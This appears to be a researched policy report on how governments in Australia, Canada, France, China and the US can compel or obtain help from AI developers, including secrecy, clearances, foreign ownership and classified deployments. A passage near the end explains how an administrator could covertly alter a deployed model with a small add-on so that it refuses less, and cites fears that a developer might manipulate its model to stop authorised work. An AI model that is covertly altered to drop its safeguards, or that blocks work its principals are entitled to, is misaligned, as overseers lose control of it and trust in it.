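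Engineers complained that these terms do not correspond to anything they recognise. A "whole class of technology" might mean all phones, all iPhones, or all iPhones with one version of the software. The narrower the class, the more the ban forbids, because a flaw in a single version would then count as systemic. The Act also defines "systemic vulnerability" separately, in the same words as "systemic weakness", which could lead lawyers to look for a difference that may not exist. Engineers also doubted that a tool made for one target would be used only on that target, because once it exists, someone can steal it or an agency can ask for it again.

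James Renwick, a barrister who was then the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM), agreed with part of this in his 2020 review. He found that the two definitions are "overlapping, create confusion and are not fit for purpose", according to InnovationAus' *Encryption laws need judicial oversight*.

Who applies the definition also matters. The expert and the retired judge must give it more weight than anything else, but they assess only Australian technical capability notices, and only if the company asks. For an ordinary assistance notice, the agency that wants the help decides whether its own demand is too dangerous. In its *Review of the amendments made by the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment*, Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, asked for compulsory technical assessments for all three instruments.

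### Can an agency secretly order one employee to act?

When the law passed, many programmers feared that an agency could go straight to one of them and forbid them to tell their employer. The Act's wording gives some basis for this fear. A designated communications provider is "a person", and one of the categories is a person who develops or updates software for use with an electronic service. Read literally, that describes a programmer at a chatbot company. The Act also sets a fine of 238 penalty units, or about A$79,000 at the 2025 rate, for providers that are not companies.

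The government answered that the law is meant to get help from businesses, and that agencies can't serve a notice on someone in their capacity as an employee. On this view, the smaller fine is for people who run a business on their own, such as the sole developer of a messaging app.

Other parts of the Act support the government's view. The secrecy offence and the clause that protects providers and their employees from lawsuits both list the two groups separately, which would be unnecessary if every employee were already a provider. The secrecy rules also allow disclosure to carry out a notice, so someone who needed a colleague's help could ask for it.

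A lone programmer at a large developer would also find it hard to slip something into important code, because other engineers review changes and might take the programmer for a spy. A more realistic danger is that a company's managers comply with a notice without telling the security team, as Yahoo's did with the email scanner.

Renwick nonetheless recommended that Parliament explicitly rule out notices to employees. The text in force in April 2025 still had the original definition.

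### How Australia has used the law

The public figures from the law's early years include only voluntary requests, with no compulsory notices of either type. Police made seven requests by June 2019, and police and the national crime commission made 11 in the following year. ASIO's figures are classified, so the counts leave out the agency with perhaps the most interest in the powers.

A senior Australian official likewise told Canadian senators in November 2026 that Australia's system relies on co-operation (Bronskill, 2026, *Australian 'lawful access' system relies on co-operation, official tells senators*). Companies may be happy to help, or they may agree because they know an order could follow, and we can't tell which from the numbers.

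Renwick concluded in INSLM's *A report concerning the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access)* that the powers were largely necessary but would be proportionate only if Parliament changed who approves them. He wanted an independent tribunal, helped by a retired judge and technical advisers, to decide on compulsory notices instead of agency heads and the attorney-general. He did not accept the government's argument that the notices were harmless in themselves because they give only "access" while a warrant gives "content". He thought the virtual world needed stronger safeguards than the physical one because the effects of a technical change are so hard to predict.

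The intelligence committee of Australia's Parliament, the PJCIS, reported in December 2021. Its *Review of TOLA Assistance and Access Regime* made 29 recommendations and supported keeping the powers with more safeguards and oversight.

By April 2025 Parliament had extended the powers to anti-corruption bodies, as Renwick had also advised, but it had not moved approval to a tribunal, and both definitions he criticised were still in the law. A company can complain to a watchdog about a notice or ask a court whether it is lawful, but it can't appeal to a judge on the ground that the notice is unwise. The privacy regulator had asked that, if judges were not going to approve notices, companies should at least have the simpler court review that applies to most federal decisions.

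### Canada's lawful-access bill

Canada, home of the AI developer Cohere, has no general law of this kind yet. A judge who issues a warrant can order a company to help carry it out, but the government can't make most online services prepare for such orders.

Canada first tried to change that in June 2025 with a border-security bill, C-2. The bill defined an electronic service broadly enough to include almost anything that stores or processes information, including chatbots. After strong opposition, the government moved the border measures into another bill and introduced a separate lawful access bill, C-22, in March 2026.

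Canada's House of Commons passed Bill C-22 on 18 June 2026, the same day as committee study. Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026) notes that members had 30 minutes to review the clauses in committee. The bill would let police compel a company to identify a customer on "reasonable grounds to suspect", a lower standard than before. It would also let the cabinet or the public safety minister require companies to have particular abilities and to keep metadata, a form of non-content data. The version the Commons passed limits metadata retention to six months, according to The Dispute Index's *Canada Bill C-22* (2026).

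The Senate's national security committee added 11 amendments in November. One tightened the definition of "systemic vulnerability", and another would allow new obligations only if they are necessary and proportionate. But *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) reports that the committee refused to limit the retention rule to data companies already collect. An AI developer that deletes its connection records to protect its users might therefore have to start keeping them.

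Officials say Canada's Bill C-22 requires no backdoors and lets a company decline a requirement that would create a systemic vulnerability (*Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026)). On 3 December, Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment to state explicitly that the bill's capability powers could never force a company to decrypt information or weaken encryption. The Senate rejected it, 49 to 13. According to law professor Michael Geist's *I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026), one senator called the amendment both unnecessary and an obstacle to police, and maintained that it could be both when a colleague questioned him.

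Supporters also said that the decryption clause copies an American law on wiretaps. Geist replies that the American law covers telephone carriers but not messaging services, which the Canadian bill includes. Signal, the encrypted messaging service, has told both houses that it would leave Canada rather than weaken its product.

The Senate passed C-22 that day by 58 votes to 6 and sent it back to the Commons, which must accept or reject the Senate's amendments before the bill can become law. The government opposed the amendment on necessity and proportionality.

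### France's intelligence law

France matters because of Mistral AI, the largest European developer of language models. A law of July 2015 put France's intelligence powers into the Internal Security Code. The prime minister authorises each use of these powers after hearing from a nine-member oversight commission, which includes judges and legislators. If the prime minister wants to authorise a use against the commission's advice, France's highest administrative court must rule within 24 hours.

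The code lets the services intercept messages and obtain connection data from telecommunications operators and hosting companies. The prime minister can also make these companies run automatic analysis of connection data on their networks to find patterns that suggest a threat. This is a compelled capability because the company has to accommodate a system it would not otherwise have. Mistral might count as a hosting company because it stores its users' chats, but the rules were written with websites and internet providers in mind.

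A company that supplies encryption in France must give authorised agents the means to decrypt within 72 hours. Agents can also ask the company to decrypt the data itself, unless it shows that it can't. Refusing can bring two years in prison and a fine of €150,000. A developer that never had the keys is therefore at much less legal risk than one that has them and refuses. In March 2025 the National Assembly rejected a proposal that would have removed much of that protection by making encrypted messaging services give investigators access.

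None of this is aimed at model weights. A 2023 defence law would be a more natural way to get them. It lets the government requisition goods and services when the country faces a serious threat.

### What China's Article 7 requires

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help. Anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

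Western governments usually read this as a duty to hand over anything the agencies ask for. The US telecommunications regulator cited Chinese law when it designated Huawei and ZTE as security threats. Huawei's lawyers had told the regulator that the law gives no power to make companies plant backdoors in their equipment. They relied on the phrase "in accordance with the law", and on Article 8, which requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations.

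The American law professor Donald Clarke found this argument unconvincing in 2019. He thought the lawyers had treated the written limits as if a company could enforce them, when no Chinese company could expect to defeat the security services in court. Jeremy Daum, who runs a website that translates Chinese laws, reads Article 7 more narrowly than most Western officials do. He considers it a general statement of civic duty, of a kind common in Chinese legislation, that does not by itself require a company to spy. But he also thinks the wording matters less than people suppose, because the authorities can pressure a company in many ways without citing any law.

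The two scholars disagree about the text but are much closer on what a company could do in practice. Their shared doubt about the courts is more useful to an AI developer than their disagreement, because a narrow reading of Article 7 would protect it little if nobody can argue that reading before an independent judge.

Other Chinese laws are more specific. The counter-terrorism law requires telecommunications and internet companies to provide technical interfaces and help with decryption. The 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to cooperate with inspections, explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work, and give regulators the technical and data support they need. These rules come closest to giving the government a direct claim on a developer's know-how. The government often has no need to demand model weights, because many leading Chinese developers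 publish theirs for anyone to download.

### The four countries compared

| | Is a judge involved? | Can the state order new capabilities? | Is there a gag? | Can the company appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Not in issuing notices | Yes, but no systemic weakness | Yes, up to five years in prison | Only on whether the notice is lawful |
| Canada (Bill C-22, not yet law) | For content, yes; the cabinet or a minister sets capability duties | Yes, but no systemic vulnerability | The 2025 bill had one for ministerial orders | The Federal Court can review whether an order is lawful |
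| France | Only if the prime minister overrides the oversight commission | Yes for analysis of network data; no general duty to redesign encryption | Yes | No special appeal, but it can defend itself if prosecuted |
| China | No | Yes in terrorism cases; disputed elsewhere | Yes | It can file a complaint, with little prospect of success in court |

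## When do companies help intelligence agencies without being compelled?

American companies have secretly given intelligence agencies telegrams and phone records without a court order. In the best-documented cases, officials approached a few senior people, told them national security depended on their help, and promised to protect them from the legal consequences. There is no public evidence of a similar secret arrangement with an AI developer, although several developers openly let government staff test their models before release.

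Some executives help out of patriotism. Others want government contracts, or worry about what a regulator might do if they refuse. A company may also get information in return. Bloomberg reported in 2013 that officials had given Google's co-founder Sergey Brin a temporary security clearance so they could tell him which Chinese military unit was linked to a 2010 attack on the company. But the telegraph and telephone companies most often asked for legal protection.

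### Project SHAMROCK, 1945–1975

During the Second World War, military censors could read every international telegram. In August 1945 the US Army wanted to keep receiving foreign governments' messages, so it sent two officers to the telegraph companies in New York. An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused", according to the Church Committee (1976), a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies. The officers then persuaded Western Union, went back to ITT, and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT's president agreed, provided the attorney general decided that the programme was not illegal. RCA also wanted to hear from the attorney general first.

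The companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part, because a 1934 law banned telegraph staff from disclosing messages. Collection still began within weeks, and the committee found no record that the attorney general had given the assurance by then. RCA and ITT supplied almost all their international traffic, while Western Union supplied only certain foreign messages. In the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

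The companies repeatedly asked for protection from prosecution. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal promised ITT and RCA, on the president's behalf, that the government would not prosecute them, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next year his office asked Congress to make the arrangement legal, then dropped the request because it did not want an open debate in the Senate. Forrestal's successor repeated the promise in 1949. As far as the committee could tell, the companies never asked again, though the programme ran for another 26 years.

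The NSA changed how it used the telegrams that companies gave it. At first its staff sorted paper tapes by hand, using codes in the headings to find foreign targets. In the 1960s RCA and ITT switched to magnetic tape, and the NSA could then search by computer for telegrams that mentioned particular Americans, including opponents of the Vietnam War. The Church Committee (1975) found no evidence that the NSA told the companies about this or that they ever asked. A company that hands over a complete copy of its traffic can't control how an agency uses it as the agency's tools improve.

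SHAMROCK came to light because of a passing reference in a CIA file to a New York office for copying telegrams. The committee lawyer who followed it up describes the investigation in *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* (Snider, 1999). Louis Tordella, the retired NSA deputy director, told him that the companies had acted out of patriotism and never "got a nickel". The defense secretary ended the programme in May 1975. In November the committee published the companies' names over President Ford's objections, and a group of people then sued the companies. Snider had argued against naming them because he feared that other companies would stop cooperating. He later concluded that companies had continued to cooperate, but with more lawyers involved and with written agreements.

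### The telephone companies after 2001

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, two telecommunications companies asked the NSA "what can we do to help?", according to a 2009 draft report by the NSA Inspector General that Snowden later leaked. The report identifies the companies only by letter. On 4 October, President Bush authorised the NSA to collect certain communications without warrants. NSA staff then visited companies and told them that taking part was voluntary.

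Companies A, B and C agreed to help the NSA and gave it the content of international calls and emails that the agency linked to al-Qaeda. Companies A and B also sent the NSA records of every call on their long-distance and international networks, in hourly or daily batches.

For legal cover, the companies relied on letters from the NSA's director, which said that the president had authorised the programme under his constitutional powers and that the attorney general considered it lawful. The NSA prepared 147 of these letters in five years. Federal wiretap law gives companies stronger protection if the attorney general certifies in writing that no warrant is needed. Companies A, B and C did not get that certification until January 2006, a month after *The New York Times* revealed the programme.

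Other companies were more cautious. Company E's chief executive agreed to supply call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics, but its top lawyer eventually decided against it. Company F, an internet provider, did not take part because it feared lawsuits. Company D supplied a small number of emails for eight months in 2003. Nobody there had the clearance to store the NSA's letters, so the NSA kept them, leaving the company without the documents it would have needed to defend itself.

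Some of the companies that took part wanted a formal instruction or order. In 2003 Company C asked for a written legal opinion and an instruction to comply, and the attorney general sent both. After the programme became public, one provider told the NSA that it would rather have a court compel it to hand over call records. In May 2006 the FISA Court issued an order that let the agency collect essentially the same records. A willing company may therefore prefer an order, which gives it a better defence if customers sue.

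### Immunity from lawsuits

Customers did sue. Congress responded in 2008 with a law that makes judges dismiss such cases if the attorney general certifies one of five things. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*, these are:

- the company acted under a FISA Court order;
- it had a written certification of the kind that A, B and C received in 2006, or one supporting a national security letter;
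- it acted under a directive, such as one under Section 702;
- it helped with a counter-terrorism programme that the president authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, after officials told it in writing that the programme was lawful;
- it did not provide the alleged help at all.

The judge must accept the certification if substantial evidence supports it. If the attorney general declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reviews the evidence in secret and may not reveal which of the five grounds applied. The public then can't tell from a dismissal whether the company helped. The law also bars states from investigating a communications provider's alleged help to an intelligence agency.

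The Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in 2011 in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*, which covered 33 lawsuits. The court quoted a Senate committee's fear that companies "might be unwilling to cooperate" in future if customers could sue them. It also noted that customers could still sue the government. The best-known suit against the government, *Jewel v. NSA*, ended in 2022 without a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful.

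An AI developer that secretly gave an agency its users' chats today would have less protection than the telephone companies did. It would need an order, a directive or a formal certification, because the fourth ground, under which a letter from the head of an agency was enough, ended in January 2007.

### RSA's random-number generator

A company can also help an agency by putting a weakness in its own product. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a particular random-number generator the default in its BSAFE toolkit, which other companies used to add encryption to their software. Encryption keys are generated from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

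The generator, called Dual_EC_DRBG, uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number gives another point, but there is no practical way to recover the number from the two points. The generator holds a secret number, *s*. It outputs the horizontal coordinate of *sQ* with 16 bits removed, and uses the horizontal coordinate of *sP* as the next secret number.

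This is secure only if nobody knows how *P* and *Q* are related. Suppose whoever chose the points made *P* equal to *dQ* and kept *d*. That person could take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and recover *sQ*. Multiplying it by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which reveals the next secret number and every output after it. Forward secrecy would not help, because the private numbers it relies on would come from the same generator.

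Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. In September 2013, after newspapers reported on Snowden documents about the NSA's work on encryption standards, the US standards agency advised against using the generator and RSA told its customers to stop using it.

RSA "categorically" denied making a secret contract to use a generator it knew was flawed. It said it had trusted the NSA's advice at the time and had never hidden their relationship, but it did not specifically deny receiving the money. The generator's mathematical weakness is certain, but nobody has publicly proved that the NSA held *d*, and the reported payment rests on Reuters' unnamed sources.

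### Early notice of software flaws

In June 2013 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft told US intelligence agencies about flaws in its software before it released the fixes. Microsoft said that early notice gave the government a head start in protecting its own systems. But an agency could also use the notice to break into unpatched foreign computers, and Bloomberg's sources said Microsoft did not ask how the government used the information.

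An AI developer faces a similar choice when its model finds a flaw in another company's software. If the developer tells an intelligence agency before it tells the company that can fix the flaw, the agency has more time to exploit it.

### What US law lets a company volunteer

The Stored Communications Act generally forbids a provider to volunteer its customers' messages or account records to the government. In an emergency, however, a provider may disclose them, but does not have to, if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It may also disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property, which could cover an attack on its service. A written certification from the attorney general can also permit disclosure.

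The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies broader permission to share information about hacking. A company may share "cyber threat indicators", such as malicious code or the internet addresses an attacker uses, even if another law would forbid it. It must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. If the man in Nairobi used a chatbot to write malware, the developer could share the malware and perhaps the prompts that produced it, but not his chats about his health.

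Sharing cybersecurity information under the 2015 law is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* reports that a company that shares gets some protection from lawsuits, and that the public can't obtain the material through freedom of information requests. The Department of Homeland Security passes what it receives to other agencies, including intelligence agencies.

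As of early December 2026, the law is due to expire on 11 December. It has already lapsed twice, first until 12 November 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025) and again for four days starting on 30 January 2026 (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). If the law lapses again, companies can still share data that no other law protects, but without the immunity this law gives them.

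### Buying data instead of demanding it

Agencies can also buy information about people from data brokers, which collect it from phone apps, advertisers and other companies. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider give non-content records to a private buyer, and it doesn't stop that buyer from selling them to an agency.

The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought phone location data, some of it from phones in the United States. In late 2023 the NSA's director told him that the agency bought records of internet connections, including some between people inside the country. Neither agency thought it needed a warrant.

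Defenders of these purchases argue that buying something on the open market is not a search, and that a ban would stop American agencies from buying data that any company or foreign spy could still buy. Critics reply that the Fourth Amendment means little if an agency can pay for data it would otherwise need a warrant to get. The *Chatrie* ruling on the privacy of phone location records supports the critics, but the police in that case had demanded the records from Google, so the ruling does not settle whether an agency may buy such records. The House voted in 2024 to ban many such purchases, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

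The dispute has also affected AI developers, because a language model can draw conclusions from far more purchased data than human analysts could read. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Scott works for EPIC, which supports two bills that would restrict such purchases. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* argues that official assurances about "mass domestic surveillance" assume that purchased data does not count as surveillance. If a developer's contract bans mass surveillance, the military may therefore still think it can use the model to analyze purchased data.

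An agency could also try to buy chats. A chatbot developer covered by the Stored Communications Act generally can't sell the content of users' conversations to anyone, but other software on a user's computer may be able to copy them. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a browser extension with millions of users, was collecting conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots and sharing them with a data broker. There is no public record of an intelligence agency buying these conversations.

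### What AI developers share openly

AI developers voluntarily report some misuse to officials. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. It said it had banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It did not publish a list of what it had given the authorities. By contrast, US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it.

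Developers also have to decide when a threat is serious enough to report. OpenAI said in 2025 that it may alert police if its reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. That June, it banned the account of a user who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had considered telling the police but decided the chats did not meet its standard. With a lower standard, OpenAI might report more attackers, but it would also send the police more chats from people writing fiction or venting anger.

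Government testing agreements concern the models rather than the users. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

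CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can see answers the public version would refuse to give. Staff from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

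Testers don't necessarily receive the weights, because a developer can run the model on its own machines and give them an account. Testing on a classified government network would probably require a copy of the weights there, as at Los Alamos. NIST's announcement does not explain who would control such a copy, or whether a participating intelligence agency could use what it learned for its own operations. Nothing in the announcement suggests that testers see customers' chats.

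The agreements are voluntary, but a developer may find it hard to stay out now that five of its main competitors have signed. Army officers used the same kind of pressure on ITT in 1945.

### Could there be secret arrangements too?

No AI developer is publicly known to have secretly volunteered chats, source code or model weights to an intelligence agency, but that is weak evidence that none has. The telephone programme stayed secret for four years. SHAMROCK lasted almost 30 years, and in its early days only two or three people at each company knew about it. When investigators asked for records in 1975, none of the companies could find a written agreement. The NSA said it had examined all its documents on the programme, but months later a junior employee produced another file.

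Companies' transparency reports would not show much about voluntary help. OpenAI's and Anthropic's national security bands count legal demands, so they exclude help given without one.

Sharing many users' chats would be risky for a developer because it would probably break the Stored Communications Act, and the developer's own engineers might notice it, as Yahoo's security team noticed the email scanner. The public did not learn of that scanner until more than a year later. Sharing weights would be less risky because users would have little ground to sue, and managers could describe the transfer to staff as part of a testing agreement that the company had already announced.

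## How do classified contracts, clearances and ownership rules open a developer to the state?

An AI company that wants classified work from the US government has to let officials vet its managers, inspect its premises and approve how it handles foreign shareholders. Some of its staff then know classified information that they aren't allowed to share with their colleagues or even the board. This gives agencies people inside the company whom they can brief in secret, and the contracts can put a model on networks that its developer can't see. None of this entitles the government to users' chats or model weights.

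### Getting a clearance

The rules are in Part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They were Defense Department policy until February 2021, when the department made them binding regulations, according to Blank Rome's *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*.

A company first needs a facility clearance, which is an official finding that it is eligible for access to classified information. eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a federal agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor the company, which cannot apply for itself. The company must be organised under US law, have a record of lawful conduct, and not be under so much foreign influence that a clearance would harm the national interest.

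Three officials in the company must hold personal clearances: the senior manager in charge, a security officer, and the head of a programme to spot employees who might leak or steal secrets. One person can hold more than one of these posts. Every other employee who handles classified material must also undergo a background investigation, sign a promise of secrecy and have a "need to know" the particular information. Under the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), cleared staff must report foreign travel and foreign contacts.

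With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get a clearance, which is awkward for AI developers because they employ many foreign researchers. A foreign engineer who wrote a model's training code might be unable to look at a fault that appears on a classified network.

### What inspectors can see

Officials usually announce an inspection but may turn up without warning. eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* lets them examine every area and container the company controls, though they must try not to intrude unnecessarily on employees' belongings. A company that refuses risks losing its clearance.

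Inspections are meant to check that the company protects classified information. Copying the weights of a commercial model would go well beyond that purpose, and the rules give inspectors no access to customers' chats.

They reach much further into the lives of employees. The company must let investigators interview staff in private, and must hand over personnel, supervisory and cybersecurity records, along with "any other records," about anyone under investigation. At an AI developer, those might include what an employee typed into the company's internal chatbot. The Stored Communications Act would probably not protect such chats, because its ban on voluntarily disclosing content applies only to services offered to the public.

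### What the board may not know

The senior manager must stay "fully informed of the facility's classified operations" and can't delegate accountability to a subordinate. Blank Rome reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees most military contractors, has signalled that it will hold these managers to account.

The other directors may know much less. Officials decide whether each one needs a clearance or whether the company can exclude him. The board excludes a director by resolving that he will not have classified information and does not hold a position from which he could harm the company's classified work.

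Suppose only two of a developer's nine directors are cleared. An agency asks a few cleared engineers to adapt a model to sort intercepted messages. The engineers can discuss the work with a cleared manager. The other seven directors may see the revenue and an unclassified contract title. If they ask whether the work is lawful, they may get an assurance but no details. They could vote to stop taking classified work altogether, but without knowing what the work was.

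Similarly, an engineer with doubts about the work could complain to an inspector general or another cleared official, but he could not describe it to an uncleared lawyer in the same office.

There is no public evidence that an AI developer's board has been kept uninformed in this way. During SHAMROCK, telegraph executives kept their boards uninformed for decades without such elaborate rules. A company with cleared staff can at least hold secret legal assurances on file, which Company D could not do, and have a cleared lawyer read them.

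A clearance also doesn't exempt a developer from the Stored Communications Act's ban on voluntarily disclosing users' chats, although fewer people would be able to notice a violation.

### Foreign shareholders

A foreign investor could use its shares to get secrets, so officials look at what they call foreign ownership, control or influence. A stake of 5% or more can require special arrangements, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, and an investor with a veto over board decisions may need stricter ones than its shareholding suggests. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes the options in the table.

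| Arrangement | When officials use it | What the foreign owner keeps | What the government gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to elect a director | Its ordinary votes | A formal commitment from the board to keep the owner away from secrets |
| Security control agreement | The owner does not control the company but can have a director | A seat on the board | Cleared American directors and a security committee |
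| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Board seats and a voice in the business | The same, and sometimes a separate decision before the company sees the most sensitive secrets |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The owner effectively controls the company | A say in five matters, such as a merger or bankruptcy | Three cleared Americans, approved by the government, who vote the owner's shares |

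The security committee (officially the "Government Security Committee") is made up of the company's own cleared directors, not civil servants. Under the two strictest arrangements, the company also needs a plan for emails, phone calls and video meetings with its foreign owner, and must report on its compliance every year. The main difference between a voting trust and a proxy agreement is that in a voting trust the owner transfers legal title to the trustees.

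Foreign investment is common in AI. OpenAI's investors include SoftBank of Japan, and Anthropic's include the state investment funds of Singapore and Qatar. No foreign-ownership agreement between either company and the government is public, so it is unclear how officials have dealt with these stakes.

Under these rules, if a Gulf state's fund bought 8% of a typical developer with no right to appoint a director, a board resolution might be enough. If the fund bought 25% and appointed a director, the developer would probably need a security control agreement, and the fund's director would sit out discussions of classified work. If the fund bought the whole company, officials could insist on proxy holders before letting the developer run models on secret networks.

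Proxy holders would matter most when an agency wants a model's weights. They must be Americans with no previous connection to the company or its foreign owner, and they need the owner's consent to sell "the corporation's assets or a substantial part". Giving an agency a licensed copy of the weights is not obviously a sale, since the company keeps the original. The proxy holders could therefore plausibly agree to it without asking the owner, and if the contract were classified, they could not tell the owner afterwards.

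A developer could avoid some of this by putting its classified work in a subsidiary. Officials process a parent and its subsidiary separately, and may decide that the parent needs no clearance. The subsidiary would have its own cleared managers and a copy of the model, and the parent's directors and investors would learn little about how the government used that copy.

### Security agreements with investors and carriers

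The government can also set conditions on foreign investment when no classified contract is involved. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews deals that would give a foreigner control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to review some smaller stakes in companies that hold critical technology or sensitive personal data. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised". Under this definition, an investor can get control through a special share or a contract as well as through a majority of votes.

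If the committee is worried, it can negotiate a security agreement as a condition of approval, or advise the president to block the deal. These agreements are usually confidential. A related group of agencies advises the Federal Communications Commission on licences for telephone and cable companies, and many of the resulting agreements are public.

The best-known agreement of this kind dates from September 2003, when a Singaporean state company was buying control of Global Crossing, which ran a worldwide network of undersea cables. The Washington Post reported in July 2013 that the terms required Global Crossing to run a network operations centre in the United States that officials could visit with 30 minutes' warning. Only American citizens screened by the government could handle surveillance requests, and in many cases they could not tell the company's executives and directors about them.

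The agreement ensured that when officials had an order or other legal authority to collect messages, they would have accessible equipment and people cleared to operate it. It did not itself provide that authority. In practice this was a compelled capability, although the company formally agreed to it.

A developer that only runs a chatbot needs no carrier's licence, so it does not have to make this kind of bargain. Google has accepted security conditions for a Pacific cable it partly owns, but they don't apply to Google's AI models. The investment committee would have more influence over a developer, because users' chats are sensitive personal data and a leading model is likely to count as critical technology. The committee could ask for terms like Global Crossing's before approving a large foreign stake in one, though there is no public record that it has done so.

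### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the War Department, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to run AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Oracle joined later the same day, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, for information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7 networks, for more restricted data.

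The companies supply different things. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division are known for their own models, while Amazon and Oracle mainly rent out computers. Nvidia makes chips but also publishes the weights of some models, which the government could have copied without a contract. DefenseScoop (2026) found it unclear whether all eight companies already had permission to operate on the networks, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions.

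A *New York Times* report carried by the Miami Herald says that the companies accepted "any lawful use", the standard Anthropic had resisted. The limits on use therefore depend on the law and on who interprets it. Just Security notes that the government does not regard its foreign intelligence programmes as mass domestic surveillance, even though they collect Americans' messages without a warrant.

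*Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a more specific clause that OpenAI negotiated. The clause, added on 2 March, forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data. OpenAI also says that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement. The clause covers only deliberate surveillance, so it may not apply to Americans whose messages turn up while an analyst is studying a foreigner.

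OpenAI says its contract locks in today's surveillance and weapons rules, so later policy changes would not loosen its limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, but it bars the model from directing such weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon could argue that "Department policy" means the policy in force when the model is used.

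### A model its developer cannot see

Users of an ordinary chatbot send their prompts over the internet to the developer's computers. A classified network is cut off from the internet, so someone has to copy the model's weights and the software that runs them onto machines inside the network. These machines may belong to a cloud company with a secure data centre or, as at Los Alamos, to the government.

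An administrator of the machines that run a model may be able to copy its weights if he can read the weight files, unless the developer has encrypted them in a way that prevents this. The contract may forbid copying, but a developer without clearance could not check whether it had happened. The prompts and answers also stay on the network, where the agency can log them but the developer's ordinary staff can't read the logs.

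An administrator who can also add files could alter the model without retraining all of it. Engineers often leave the original weights untouched and train a small add-on. If *W* is a grid of weights, they train two much thinner grids, *B* and *A*, and run the model with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold 320,000, about 0.3% of that. An agency could use such an add-on to teach the model its jargon or make it refuse less often. It could do this without the Defense Production Act, though it might breach its contract. If it trained the add-on on secret documents, the result would presumably be secret too, and the developer would need cleared staff to examine it.

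Anthropic said in an April court filing that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch", Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. The Pentagon can test each model before using it. The government at first justified its supply-chain label largely by arguing that Anthropic kept a back door into deployed models, but later retreated from that claim.

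In the appeals court ruling that upheld the label, Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear is compatible with Anthropic's account, because a developer that can't change the version already on the network can still decide how to train the next one, or whether to supply it.

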